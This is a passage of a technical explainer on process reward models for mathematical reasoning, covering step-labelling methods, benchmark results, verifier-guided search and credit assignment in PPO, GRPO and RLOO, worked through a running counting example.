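Zhang and colleagues began with Monte Carlo labels for six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. PRMs trained on these labels scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on PRM800K, a much smaller set of human labels, scored 56.5.

To find out why, the team compared PRMs trained on four sets of labels. Two of the sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge. The team also ran a best-of-8 test on seven benchmarks, in which each PRM selected one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on the final answer.

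| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Excluding Math-Shepherd's data, the ranking on best-of-8 exactly reverses the ranking on ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels did best at selecting answers and worst at finding errors, while the human labels did the opposite. Math-Shepherd's labels, which are also Monte Carlo estimates, came last on both tests.

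The differences are small on best-of-8, where simple majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%, and much larger on ProcessBench. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is the cleanest, because both sets of labels cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them did best on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

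### Why a wrong step can pass and a right one can fail

The study attributes the reversal to the fact that a Monte Carlo label measures whether the completer can still reach the answer. In the running example, the false claim had a 57% chance of getting the hard label "correct". With the stronger model, which recovers 70% of the time, that chance would rise to more than 99.9%.

The opposite mistake occurs when the completer is too weak. Suppose a third model can finish the problem from the sound plan only 5% of the time. There is then a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight of its continuations fail and the plan gets the label "wrong".

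More sampling doesn't solve this. With 100 continuations, the original completer would almost certainly recover from the false claim at least once, so the hard label would be "correct" nearly every time. Requiring two successes out of eight would let the false claim pass only 19% of the time, but it would also reject more correct steps. If the completer succeeds from a correct step a quarter of the time, that step would fail 37% of the time instead of 10%. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose.

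Results on the separate problem sets fit this explanation. On the easy GSM8K problems, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1 of the four, 74.0. On Omni-MATH its F1 was 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. It found the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly flagged an error in 45.6% of the flawless ones. These false alarms would be expected if completers often fail to reach the right answer from correct steps on very hard problems.

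Best-of-8 is a more lenient test because it gives credit for a right final answer even when the reasoning is flawed. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. On average over the four problem sets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM in 58.1%. These errors are hard for a human reviewer to find too, since the final answer is correct.

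Zhang and colleagues suspect that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has turned some of them into outcome models. Four of the published PRMs they tested gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When they applied an ordinary ORM to each prefix, it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several PRMs.

Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between best-of-8 accuracy and PRMBench scores across seven PRMs, with a rank correlation of −0.05. But the PRMs differed by less than three percentage points in best-of-8 accuracy, which gave little basis for ranking them.

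### Cleaning up Monte Carlo labels

To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. The team's final PRMs, with reported scores of 73.5 and 78.3, were trained on a larger dataset filtered in the same way.

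In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the filter outside mathematics, to train a PRM for models that write software tests. They kept an attempt only if DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as judge, agreed with the Monte Carlo label on every step.

Ding and colleagues wanted to reduce the noise without a stronger judge. They first measured it by running eight continuations from the steps of ProcessBench solutions and comparing the resulting error labels with human labels. The labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the continuations and for 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems that the model writing the continuations seldom solved. With the Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually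 solved, where it could repair the mistake.

Their method, SCAN, therefore trains on problems that the completer solves fairly often. It also softens the labels for the two steps before the supposed error, because the real error often lies just before it. Each of these labels is the success rate after the step divided by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. The running example illustrates the arithmetic, though SCAN might well leave it out as too hard. One of eight continuations from the false claim succeeds and none from step 3, so the supposed error is step 3. The false claim's label is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 1. The sound plan keeps its label of 1, since 0.625 / 0.25 is above 1.

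SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1% with the Llama model and 29.4% with the Qwen model. Part of this reduction presumably comes from dropping the hardest problems. The resulting PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of a PRM trained on human labels. In a check of 60 errors, the SCAN PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo estimation can't remove the noise from wrong steps in solutions that end with the right answer.

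### High scores for plausible mistakes

Besides noise, PRMs approve wrong steps because most of their training labels are positive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are correct. A flawed solution usually contains several good steps before its first error. Cross-entropy training pushes a network to give steps it can't tell apart their average label as a score. If 73% of those steps are correct, all of them should score 0.73, which is accurate as an average, but a cut-off of 0.5 then approves every one, including the wrong ones.

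PRISM, a method published in June 2026, trains on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix and pushes the better step's score above the worse one's. For harder comparisons, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. In a correct solution to the running example, "the answer is 32" would count as wrong directly after the problem, before any counting. PRISM therefore treats true statements that come too early as errors, as well as false statements.

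On PRMBench, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM approved 69.3% of wrong steps. PRISM cut this false-positive rate to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on pairs without the extra examples lowered the false-positive rate only to 61.1%, and using the extra examples with the usual loss lowered it only to 67.0%. A stricter cut-off could also make the original PRM approve fewer wrong steps and reject more correct ones, but Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM has a better trade-off across cut-offs.

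The PRISM paper also claims an improvement in F1 on ProcessBench, but its detailed results don't support this. On MATH, the share of errors found rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of flawless solutions passed fell from 91.1% to 82.0%, so F1 slipped from 77.2 to 77.0. On OlympiadBench, F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. PRISM catches more errors but raises more false alarms, which may suit some uses better than others.

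The PRM from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues scores each step using all the later steps and its own judgments of earlier ones, because an apparent mistake can turn out to be a deliberate detour. Without the later steps, the PRM picked the wrong location in 37.6% of cases, and with them in 15.7%. This suits reviewing finished work, since scoring a step in an unfinished solution requires generating the rest first.

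The model was also tested on records of software agents, where the task was to find the earliest wrong step. The 14-billion-parameter version found it in 54.0% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. Accuracy ranged from 46% on simulated household tasks to 67% on general research questions.

### What a good F1 leaves open

PRMs with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained with SCAN scores 44.2 and the one trained on human labels scores 44.3. The SCAN-trained PRM finds 37.8% of first errors and passes 53.1% of flawless solutions. The PRM trained on human labels finds only 29.8% of first errors but passes 86.1% of flawless solutions, so it raises far fewer false alarms.

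The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common errors are. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM finds 55.2% of first errors on Omni-MATH and passes 83.0% of error-free solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain an error. The PRM would locate about 55 of the first errors and raise about 153 false alarms on error-free solutions, so at most 27% of its alarms would point to a first error. If half the solutions contained an error, that share could be as high as 76%.

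F1 also doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. Squaring every score and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 would leave every verdict and the F1 unchanged, but a step that had scored 0.8 would now score 0.64. At most one of those two scores can match how often such steps are actually correct.

Finding the first error also does not establish why a solution failed. Suppose the solution in the running example had gone back after the false claim, replaced the 4 with the correct 8, and then miscalculated 40 − 8 as 31. Annotators would still mark the false claim as the first error, and a PRM that picked it would get full credit, even though the wrong answer came from the subtraction. To test whether a step caused a failure, one would have to replace it, run many continuations from both versions,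 and compare how often they succeed.

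## How are step values used to steer a search?

A PRM that often misses the first error in a solution can still help a model reach right answers, because search mostly depends on ranking better candidates above worse ones. Some methods rank finished solutions, while others rank unfinished ones to decide which ones the model continues.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most frequent answer.

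These methods can't change what the policy writes. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a right answer, and without one, even a perfect scorer has no correct solution to choose.

### Beam search over steps

Beam search uses the scores while the solutions are unfinished. It keeps a fixed number of prefixes, has the policy write several next steps for each, scores every extended prefix and keeps the best. It repeats this until the kept solutions are complete.

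Suppose a search on the running example keeps two prefixes and writes two extensions of each, and that its scorer returns the true values. In the first round, the policy writes four openings. The sound plan scores 0.60, a plan to list the numbers in order 0.35, a restatement of the question 0.25, and the claim that the answer is simply 24 + 16 = 40 scores 0.02. The search keeps the first two and extends them:

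| Kept prefix | Next step | Value | Square root of value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the count | Take the 8 multiples of 12 as the overlap | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Plan the count | Take the 4 multiples of 24 as the overlap | 0.10 | 0.32 | No |
| List the numbers | Notice that every block of 12 contains 4 of them | 0.80 | 0.89 | Yes |
| List the numbers | Go on listing one at a time | 0.30 | 0.55 | No |

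In the third round, the policy writes two endings for each kept prefix. For one prefix, it writes 24 + 16 − 8 = 32 and an ending with an arithmetic error that gives 33. For the other, it writes 8 × 4 = 32 and 9 × 4 = 36, which counts one block too many. The search keeps the two solutions that end in 32. It has written twelve steps to get two three-step solutions, twice as many as two independent attempts would take.

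The fourth column shows the values from a badly distorted scorer. It overrates every step, giving the false claim 0.32 instead of 0.10, but the order is the same, so the search keeps the same prefixes. The same holds for any monotone distortion, meaning one that never changes which of two candidates scores higher. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) state the condition formally in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. If a PRM correctly ranks the possible next steps by their chance of leading to a solution, always taking the top-ranked step is optimal.

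Methods that add or average scores depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In the earlier voting example, the answer 36 won with three scores of 0.4, while the correct answer, 32, had one score of 0.9. Squaring the scores preserves their order but changes the totals to 0.48 for 36 and 0.81 for 32, so 32 wins. Best-of-N would return 32 in both cases because it uses only the highest score. If a system uses scores to decide how long to keep searching, they also need to be calibrated.

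### Tree search and the value network from PPO

Unlike beam search, which never returns to a prefix it has dropped, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps all the options in a tree and revisits them as its estimates change. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined MCTS with a policy network and a value network to play board games at a superhuman level. Researchers later applied MCTS to text, but often scored unfinished text with hand-written rules or with classifiers trained only on complete texts. In *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that PPO already trains a critic to score unfinished text, and that developers usually discard this critic after training. PRMs were also used mainly outside the search at first. Zheng and colleagues describe early work that used them mainly to rank finished solutions, followed by methods that built them into the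 search.

The version by Liu and colleagues builds a new tree for every token. Each round has four stages:

1. Select: starting from the current text, follow the most promising options until reaching one that the search has not yet explored.
2. Expand: add the policy's most probable next tokens below it.
3. Evaluate: score the newly reached prefix with the value network.
4. Back up: use this score to update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the start.

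The selection rule chooses the option a with the largest

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value found so far below that option, p is the policy's probability for it, N(s) counts visits to the current prefix and N(s, a) counts visits to the option. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as visits to an option accumulate, so neglected options get another chance.

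The same rule works for whole steps. After the sound plan in the running example, suppose the policy takes the correct overlap with probability 0.625 and the false one with probability 0.375, and let c be 1. Following Liu and colleagues, both options start with the plan's value, 0.60. The correct overlap scores 1.23 and the false one 0.98, so the first visit goes to the correct overlap, and it returns a value of 0.90. If later visits confirm that value, the correct overlap scores 1.21 after three visits, while the score of the unvisited false overlap has risen to 1.35. The fourth visit therefore goes to the false overlap, returns 0.10 and lowers its score to 0.52. After the last round, the system chooses according to the visit counts.

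Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks such as continuing a negative opening in a positive tone. Compared with sampling from the same PPO-trained policy, the share of texts with the desired tone rose by 34 percentage points for positive continuations and 26 points for negative ones. Using the same value network to choose the best of 50 finished texts brought little or no improvement. Unlike most PRMs, the value network had the advantage of having learned to predict rewards for the same policy it was guiding. The tasks also concerned tone, toxicity and helpfulness, where a few words can decide the result, so the findings are weak evidence about long mathematical reasoning.

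### Value-Guided Search

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens, revisit earlier work and break lines in the middle of a thought, which makes "a step" hard to define. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by training a value model that can score a partial response ending at any token.

They began with 94,000 competition-style problems and removed those with ambiguous or uncheckable answers, leaving about 50,000. For each problem, they generated 14 solutions with distilled DeepSeek models of four sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish it from each point, producing 56 completions per problem. After they dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, about 2.5 million completions on 45,000 problems remained.

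Each completion has one of three labels: correct, incorrect, or incomplete because it hit the length limit. The value model is a 1.5-billion-parameter network that predicts the label after every token of the completion. Training again uses the cross-entropy loss, here averaged over the T tokens of a completion with label κ:

−(1/T) × Σ ln f(κ | problem, prefix, first t tokens of the completion)

where f is the probability that the network gives to the label and the sum runs over t. The probability of "correct" is the score. With perfect training it would equal the value of the text under the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the completions, even when a larger model wrote the text so far.

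The search works on blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of N, it keeps N/2 unfinished responses, writes two continuation blocks for each and keeps the better block of each pair. At larger budgets, it splits into several independent searches to preserve variety. A weighted vote among the finished responses then decides the answer. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best among sizes from 16 to 16,384. Since responses can't exceed 16,384 tokens, the value model guides each one only a few times.

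Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four American high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025:

| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Much of the gain for the smallest generator came from the final vote. When the value model only weighted the votes of independently sampled responses, accuracy was already 43.2%. Steering added 2.5 percentage points, the equivalent of three problems. Choosing blocks at random gave worse results at every budget, so the value model did contribute to the search itself. The search also produced shorter responses, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793. Up to half of the unguided model's responses reached the length limit, so some of the improvement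 may come from finishing more often.

The same paper tests when the size of a score matters. Wang and colleagues trained a second scorer on pairs of right and wrong responses, with a loss that rewards only the correct order. Best-of-N chose the same responses whether it used the raw scores or scores mapped to between 0 and 1 by the logistic function, but weighted voting scaled well with larger budgets only when it used the mapped scores.

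According to the paper, search needs much less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and scoring adds only 0.024% to the computation needed for generation. That estimate counts one token per scored block, but a separate value model has to process every token in the block. By the paper's formula, this takes about as much arithmetic as generating the block with a model of the same size, though it takes less time because the value model can process the whole block at once. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, scoring adds about a tenth to the arithmetic of generation.

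### Steering a search agent

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) applied the method to an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A step here is whatever the agent writes before the next result comes back, usually a search query. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent must find the one person or thing that meets several conditions scattered over many documents, which can take up to 200 steps.

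The researchers first trained the agent on this task with reinforcement learning, then trained a value model with 4 billion parameters on the agent's own attempts. At every step, the agent writes two candidates and carries out the one with the higher predicted chance of success. With 17 such runs and a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.4% on a subset of 230 questions. The runs also found more of the relevant documents, though the value model wasn't trained to predict that. The weighted vote did better than a plain majority vote, and choosing the single highest-scoring run did worse.

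A simpler method, without a value model, came within about two questions of the guided search. The researchers ran a related version of the agent 20 times and had it combine the answers, which raised accuracy from 58.5% to 69.5%. Because the guided agent writes two candidates per step, its 17 runs generate about as much text as 34 ordinary ones. The simpler method worked on all six of *KARL*'s tasks, several of which call for open-ended answers that can't be decided by a vote.

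### Why a wider search can do worse

Choosing the step with the highest score favours steps that the scorer overrates. Suppose eight possible steps all have a true value of 0.60, and the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the eight scores will average about 0.74. This overestimate is harmless when the steps are equally good, but a bad step with a large enough error can displace a good one. If each bad step has an independent 5% chance of outscoring the only good one, the good step scores highest 86% of the time when there are three bad steps and 46% of the time when there are fifteen. A wider search also finds more good steps, so its net effect has to be measured.

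Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. The table shows how many percentage points search gained or lost relative to sampling on MATH problems of different difficulty, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator:

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, left out of training |
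|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search came out ahead when it produced one solution but fell behind when it produced 32, especially on harder problems. It fell behind even though it wrote eight candidates for every step it kept. In 77% to 89% of value-guided search's failures, the policy had at some point written a prefix that could still lead to the right answer, but the scorer dropped every such prefix.

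These losses overstate the practical damage, because the measure doesn't require picking out the right solution. Independent samples vary more than the solutions a search keeps, so at least one of them is more likely to be right. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer finally chosen, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated much more text. When the search always took the highest-scoring next step, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 left accuracy about the same, at 71.6% and 71.2%.

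The scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before that. Beam search has to use the earlier scores, while best-of-N can use the later ones. Cinquin and colleagues think the weakness of the early scores explains why MCTS ranked best among the searches, since their version of it used only the scores of completed solutions.

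Accuracy also suffers when the scorer was trained on a different kind of text from the text it scores. Two PRMs trained on short solutions barely improved accuracy when Wang and colleagues used them to guide the long reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With the Qwen team's PRM, search reached 40.2%, compared with 39.7% for majority voting. Their own value model was trained on completions from the smallest generator, and its advantage shrank to 1.4 points with the largest. On one of the four competitions, majority voting with the largest generator scored 67.0%, compared with 59.6% for search guided by the value model. Wang and colleagues expect value models to need retraining as generators change.

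A larger model that writes one long chain of thought can match search with a smaller model while using less computation. In the same tests, one response from the full DeepSeek-R1 was right 60.8% of the time, about as often as search with the 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64 responses. By the paper's estimates, generating the 64 responses takes about 24 times as much arithmetic as generating the single one, although the larger model needs far more memory. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) proposes another demanding baseline, in which the model samples many complete solutions and checks them itself, partly by comparing them to locate errors. The paper argues that any more elaborate search should improve faster than this baseline as the budget grows.

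One response to unreliable scores is to follow them less strictly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a PRM's estimate that a step is correct by a second model's estimate that the solution will succeed, then accepts the step with the resulting probability. A step with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would be accepted 45% of the time. The method tries up to five candidates before falling back on a weighted random choice. It builds several solutions this way and chooses the final answer by majority vote. The paper reports higher average accuracy than with beam search or voting alone. Because the method depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, it is, unlike beam search, sensitive to distortions that preserve the scores' order.

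All these tests of search on math problems used generators with at most 14 billion parameters, so they do not show how much a value model can improve the results of a much stronger generator.

### The record of rejected options

Unlike an ordinary attempt, a search generates a set of alternatives with a score for each. In the beam-search example, a saved record would list the false claim about multiples of 24 at 0.10 next to the correct overlap at 0.90. A person reviewing the solution could see that the model had written both and that the scorer rated the correct one much higher.

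Wang and colleagues print several pairs of chosen and rejected blocks. In one problem, a child moves the first digit of a four-digit number under a square root to the front of the root. The rejected block wrongly moves the digit to the end of the number as well, and scores 0.337. The chosen block reads the problem correctly and scores 0.999. The 0.337 score estimates a value, not the probability that the reading is correct, so a person has to find the misreading without help from the score.

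The record also covers only what the policy wrote. If both extensions of the sound plan had used the multiples of 24, the record would contain two versions of the same mistake and no better option. Beam search doesn't finish the prefixes it rejects, so their chance of reaching a correct answer is unknown unless someone runs continuations from them. In *KARL*, the agent never runs the rejected search queries, so the documents they would have found are unknown.

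The scores of the chosen options tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best of eight equal steps appeared to have a value of 0.74. Visit counts from MCTS need even more care, because they depend on the policy's probabilities and the constant c as well as on the values. An option that received 90 of 100 visits could have a chance of success far below 90%.

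## What does the critic in PPO do, and what do GRPO and RLOO put in its place?

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the policy, making the steps that lead to reward more probable. To do this, it needs a number for each token the policy wrote, which determines how much to raise or lower that token's probability. PPO computes these numbers with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each prefix. GRPO and RLOO have no critic and instead compare the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

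### The policy gradient and the baseline

A policy's probabilities depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network. For any answer y to a prompt x, there is a small change of parameters that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Its direction is written ∇ log π(y | x). The policy gradient is the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The average reward is the sum of π(y | x) × r(y) over all answers, and ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, so the policy gradient is

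g = E[ r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The oldest method, REINFORCE, samples some answers and averages this product over them. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, explain that this estimate is right on average but can vary a great deal from sample to sample. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. Subtracting it leaves the average alone, because

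E[ b × ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0.

Suppose a toy policy with a single parameter answers correctly 25% of the time, and ∇ log π is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the sampled gradient is 0.75 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, which averages 0.1875. With the policy's success rate of 0.25 as the baseline, the gradients become 0.5625 and 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047. A baseline of 0.75 would remove the variance entirely in this example, but the success rate can be estimated from rewards alone.

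An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token's gradient can have its own weight. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists weights that give the correct gradient on average, including the total reward, the reward minus a baseline computed from the prefix, and the token's advantage. The advantage gives almost the lowest variance, but its true value is unknown, so a training method has to estimate it.

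### PPO's critic

PPO, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the old policy wrote it. For a token with estimated advantage A, PPO maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, nothing more is gained once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.8 times.

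The advantage A comes from the critic. It reads a prefix and outputs one number, V(s). In language-model training it is usually about as large as the policy. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use the policy's own architecture with a single-number output and minimise the squared error

( V(s) − target )²

When the only reward comes at the end, the simplest way to train the critic is to have it predict that reward from every prefix of the attempt. The best prediction at each prefix is the value, which is 0.60 after the sound plan in the running example.

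A PPO critic learns from final results alone, so it needs no step labels. Cobbe and colleagues trained their token-level verifier the same way, but for a fixed policy. A PPO critic has to keep adjusting to a policy that changes with every update.

The critic's output is a success probability only if the reward depends on success alone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, describes the standard form of PPO for language models, which deducts a penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from a reference model. A critic trained on this reward predicts success minus future penalties. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty has become less common in training on checkable answers, and many developers turn it off.

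### From values to advantages

Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, turns the critic's values into advantages. They developed it for simulated robots learning to walk, and PPO for language models uses the same formula. It starts from the quantity

δ(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

where r(t) is the reward after step t and the value of a finished attempt is 0. (The original also discounts later rewards, which Wei and colleagues do not do.) Before the last step, δ is simply the change in the critic's value. At the last step, it is the final reward minus the last value.

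One could use δ(t) alone as the advantage of step t. One could also look two steps ahead and use δ(t) + δ(t+1), in which the value between the two steps cancels, so the estimate relies on the critic's judgement one step later. Looking all the way ahead leaves only the final reward minus V(s(t)). Schulman and colleagues average all these estimates, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, for some λ between 0 and 1. Since δ(t) appears in every estimate, its weights add up to 1. Since δ(t+1) is missing only from the shortest, its weights add up to λ. The result is

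A(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

For the running example, assume the critic returns the true values 0.25, 0.60 and 0.10. The final reward is 0.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the count | +0.35 | +0.075 | −0.25 |
| 2. Take multiples of 24 as the overlap | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3. Answer 36 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 1, each step's advantage estimate is the final outcome minus the critic's value before that step. The attempt failed, so every step gets a negative estimate, including the sound plan. Training can tolerate this because the estimates average out over many attempts. The plan gets +0.75 in the 60% of attempts that succeed after it and −0.25 in the 40% that fail, for an average of +0.35, its true advantage. An inaccurate critic makes these estimates noisier but doesn't bias the gradient.

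With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's values, so a single attempt gives the right figure for each step if those values are right. Suppose the critic wrongly put the value after the false claim at 0.70. The false claim would then get +0.10 and the final answer −0.70, and training would make the mistake more likely. More attempts would not help, because the critic would repeat its error in each one. With λ = 1, the false claim would still get −0.60.

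In the table, the plan's advantage turns negative once λ exceeds about 0.62, so judging a step from a single advantage in a PPO training log requires knowing λ.

The effect of λ also depends on the answer's length. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight below 10⁻²² at a token 1,000 positions earlier. Wei and colleagues follow VAPO, a variant of PPO for long reasoning, and set λ to 1 − 1/(αH) for an answer of H tokens. The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token of any long answer. This weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

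### GRPO and RLOO on eight answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A(i) = ( r(i) − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the running example and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

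RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer with the average of the others:

A(i) = r(i) − mean of the other answers

For a correct answer, one of the other seven is also correct, so its figure is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so its figure is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
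| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With eight answers per group, its advantages are exactly seven eighths of RLOO's. The group mean includes each answer's own reward, so subtracting it removes part of that answer's credit. Gong and colleagues note that, for groups of G answers, the resulting gradient is on average (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. This shortens the step without changing its average direction.

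Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for 0/1 rewards, a GRPO step on one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G for k correct answers out of G, times the difference between the average ∇ log π of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its step is scaled by the square of the standard deviation instead. A group with one correct answer in eight therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

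The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a short answer counts for more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this favours shorter correct answers. Each token in a long wrong answer also gets a smaller penalty, which may be one reason answers grow longer during training. Dr. GRPO also removes this division by answer length. Several open-source versions of PPO have the same bias, so it isn't specific to methods without a critic.

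All three methods give every token of an answer the same advantage, so if the attempt that ended in 36 was one of the eight, GRPO assigns −0.58 even to the tokens of its sound plan. These methods estimate only the value of the prompt, here 2/8 = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.15. If all eight answers are wrong, every token gets 0, which happens in about two out of three groups when the policy solves the problem 5% of the time.

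The policy can still learn which steps are good, through the same averaging that makes λ = 1 work. With a baseline of 0.25, attempts that take the correct overlap after the plan have an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.25 = +0.65, and attempts that take the false one have an average advantage of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. The difference of 0.80 equals the difference between the two steps' true advantages. It appears only when averaging over many answers, and the algorithm doesn't have to compute it for any step.

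A larger group estimates the prompt's value better, but with a fixed budget it leaves room for fewer prompts. With 1,024 answers per update, a group size of 8 covers 128 prompts and a group size of 64 only 16. Gong and colleagues derive the best size as

G = 1 + √( c₃ / c₁ )

where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts and c₃ measures the noise that comes from estimating the baseline with a finite group. If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best size is 8. In their measurements the best size differed between datasets and changed in the course of training.

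*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model, a PRM, scores every step. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer. The advantage can therefore differ between steps of the same answer, but it is only as reliable as the PRM's scores.

### Is GRPO secretly a process reward model?

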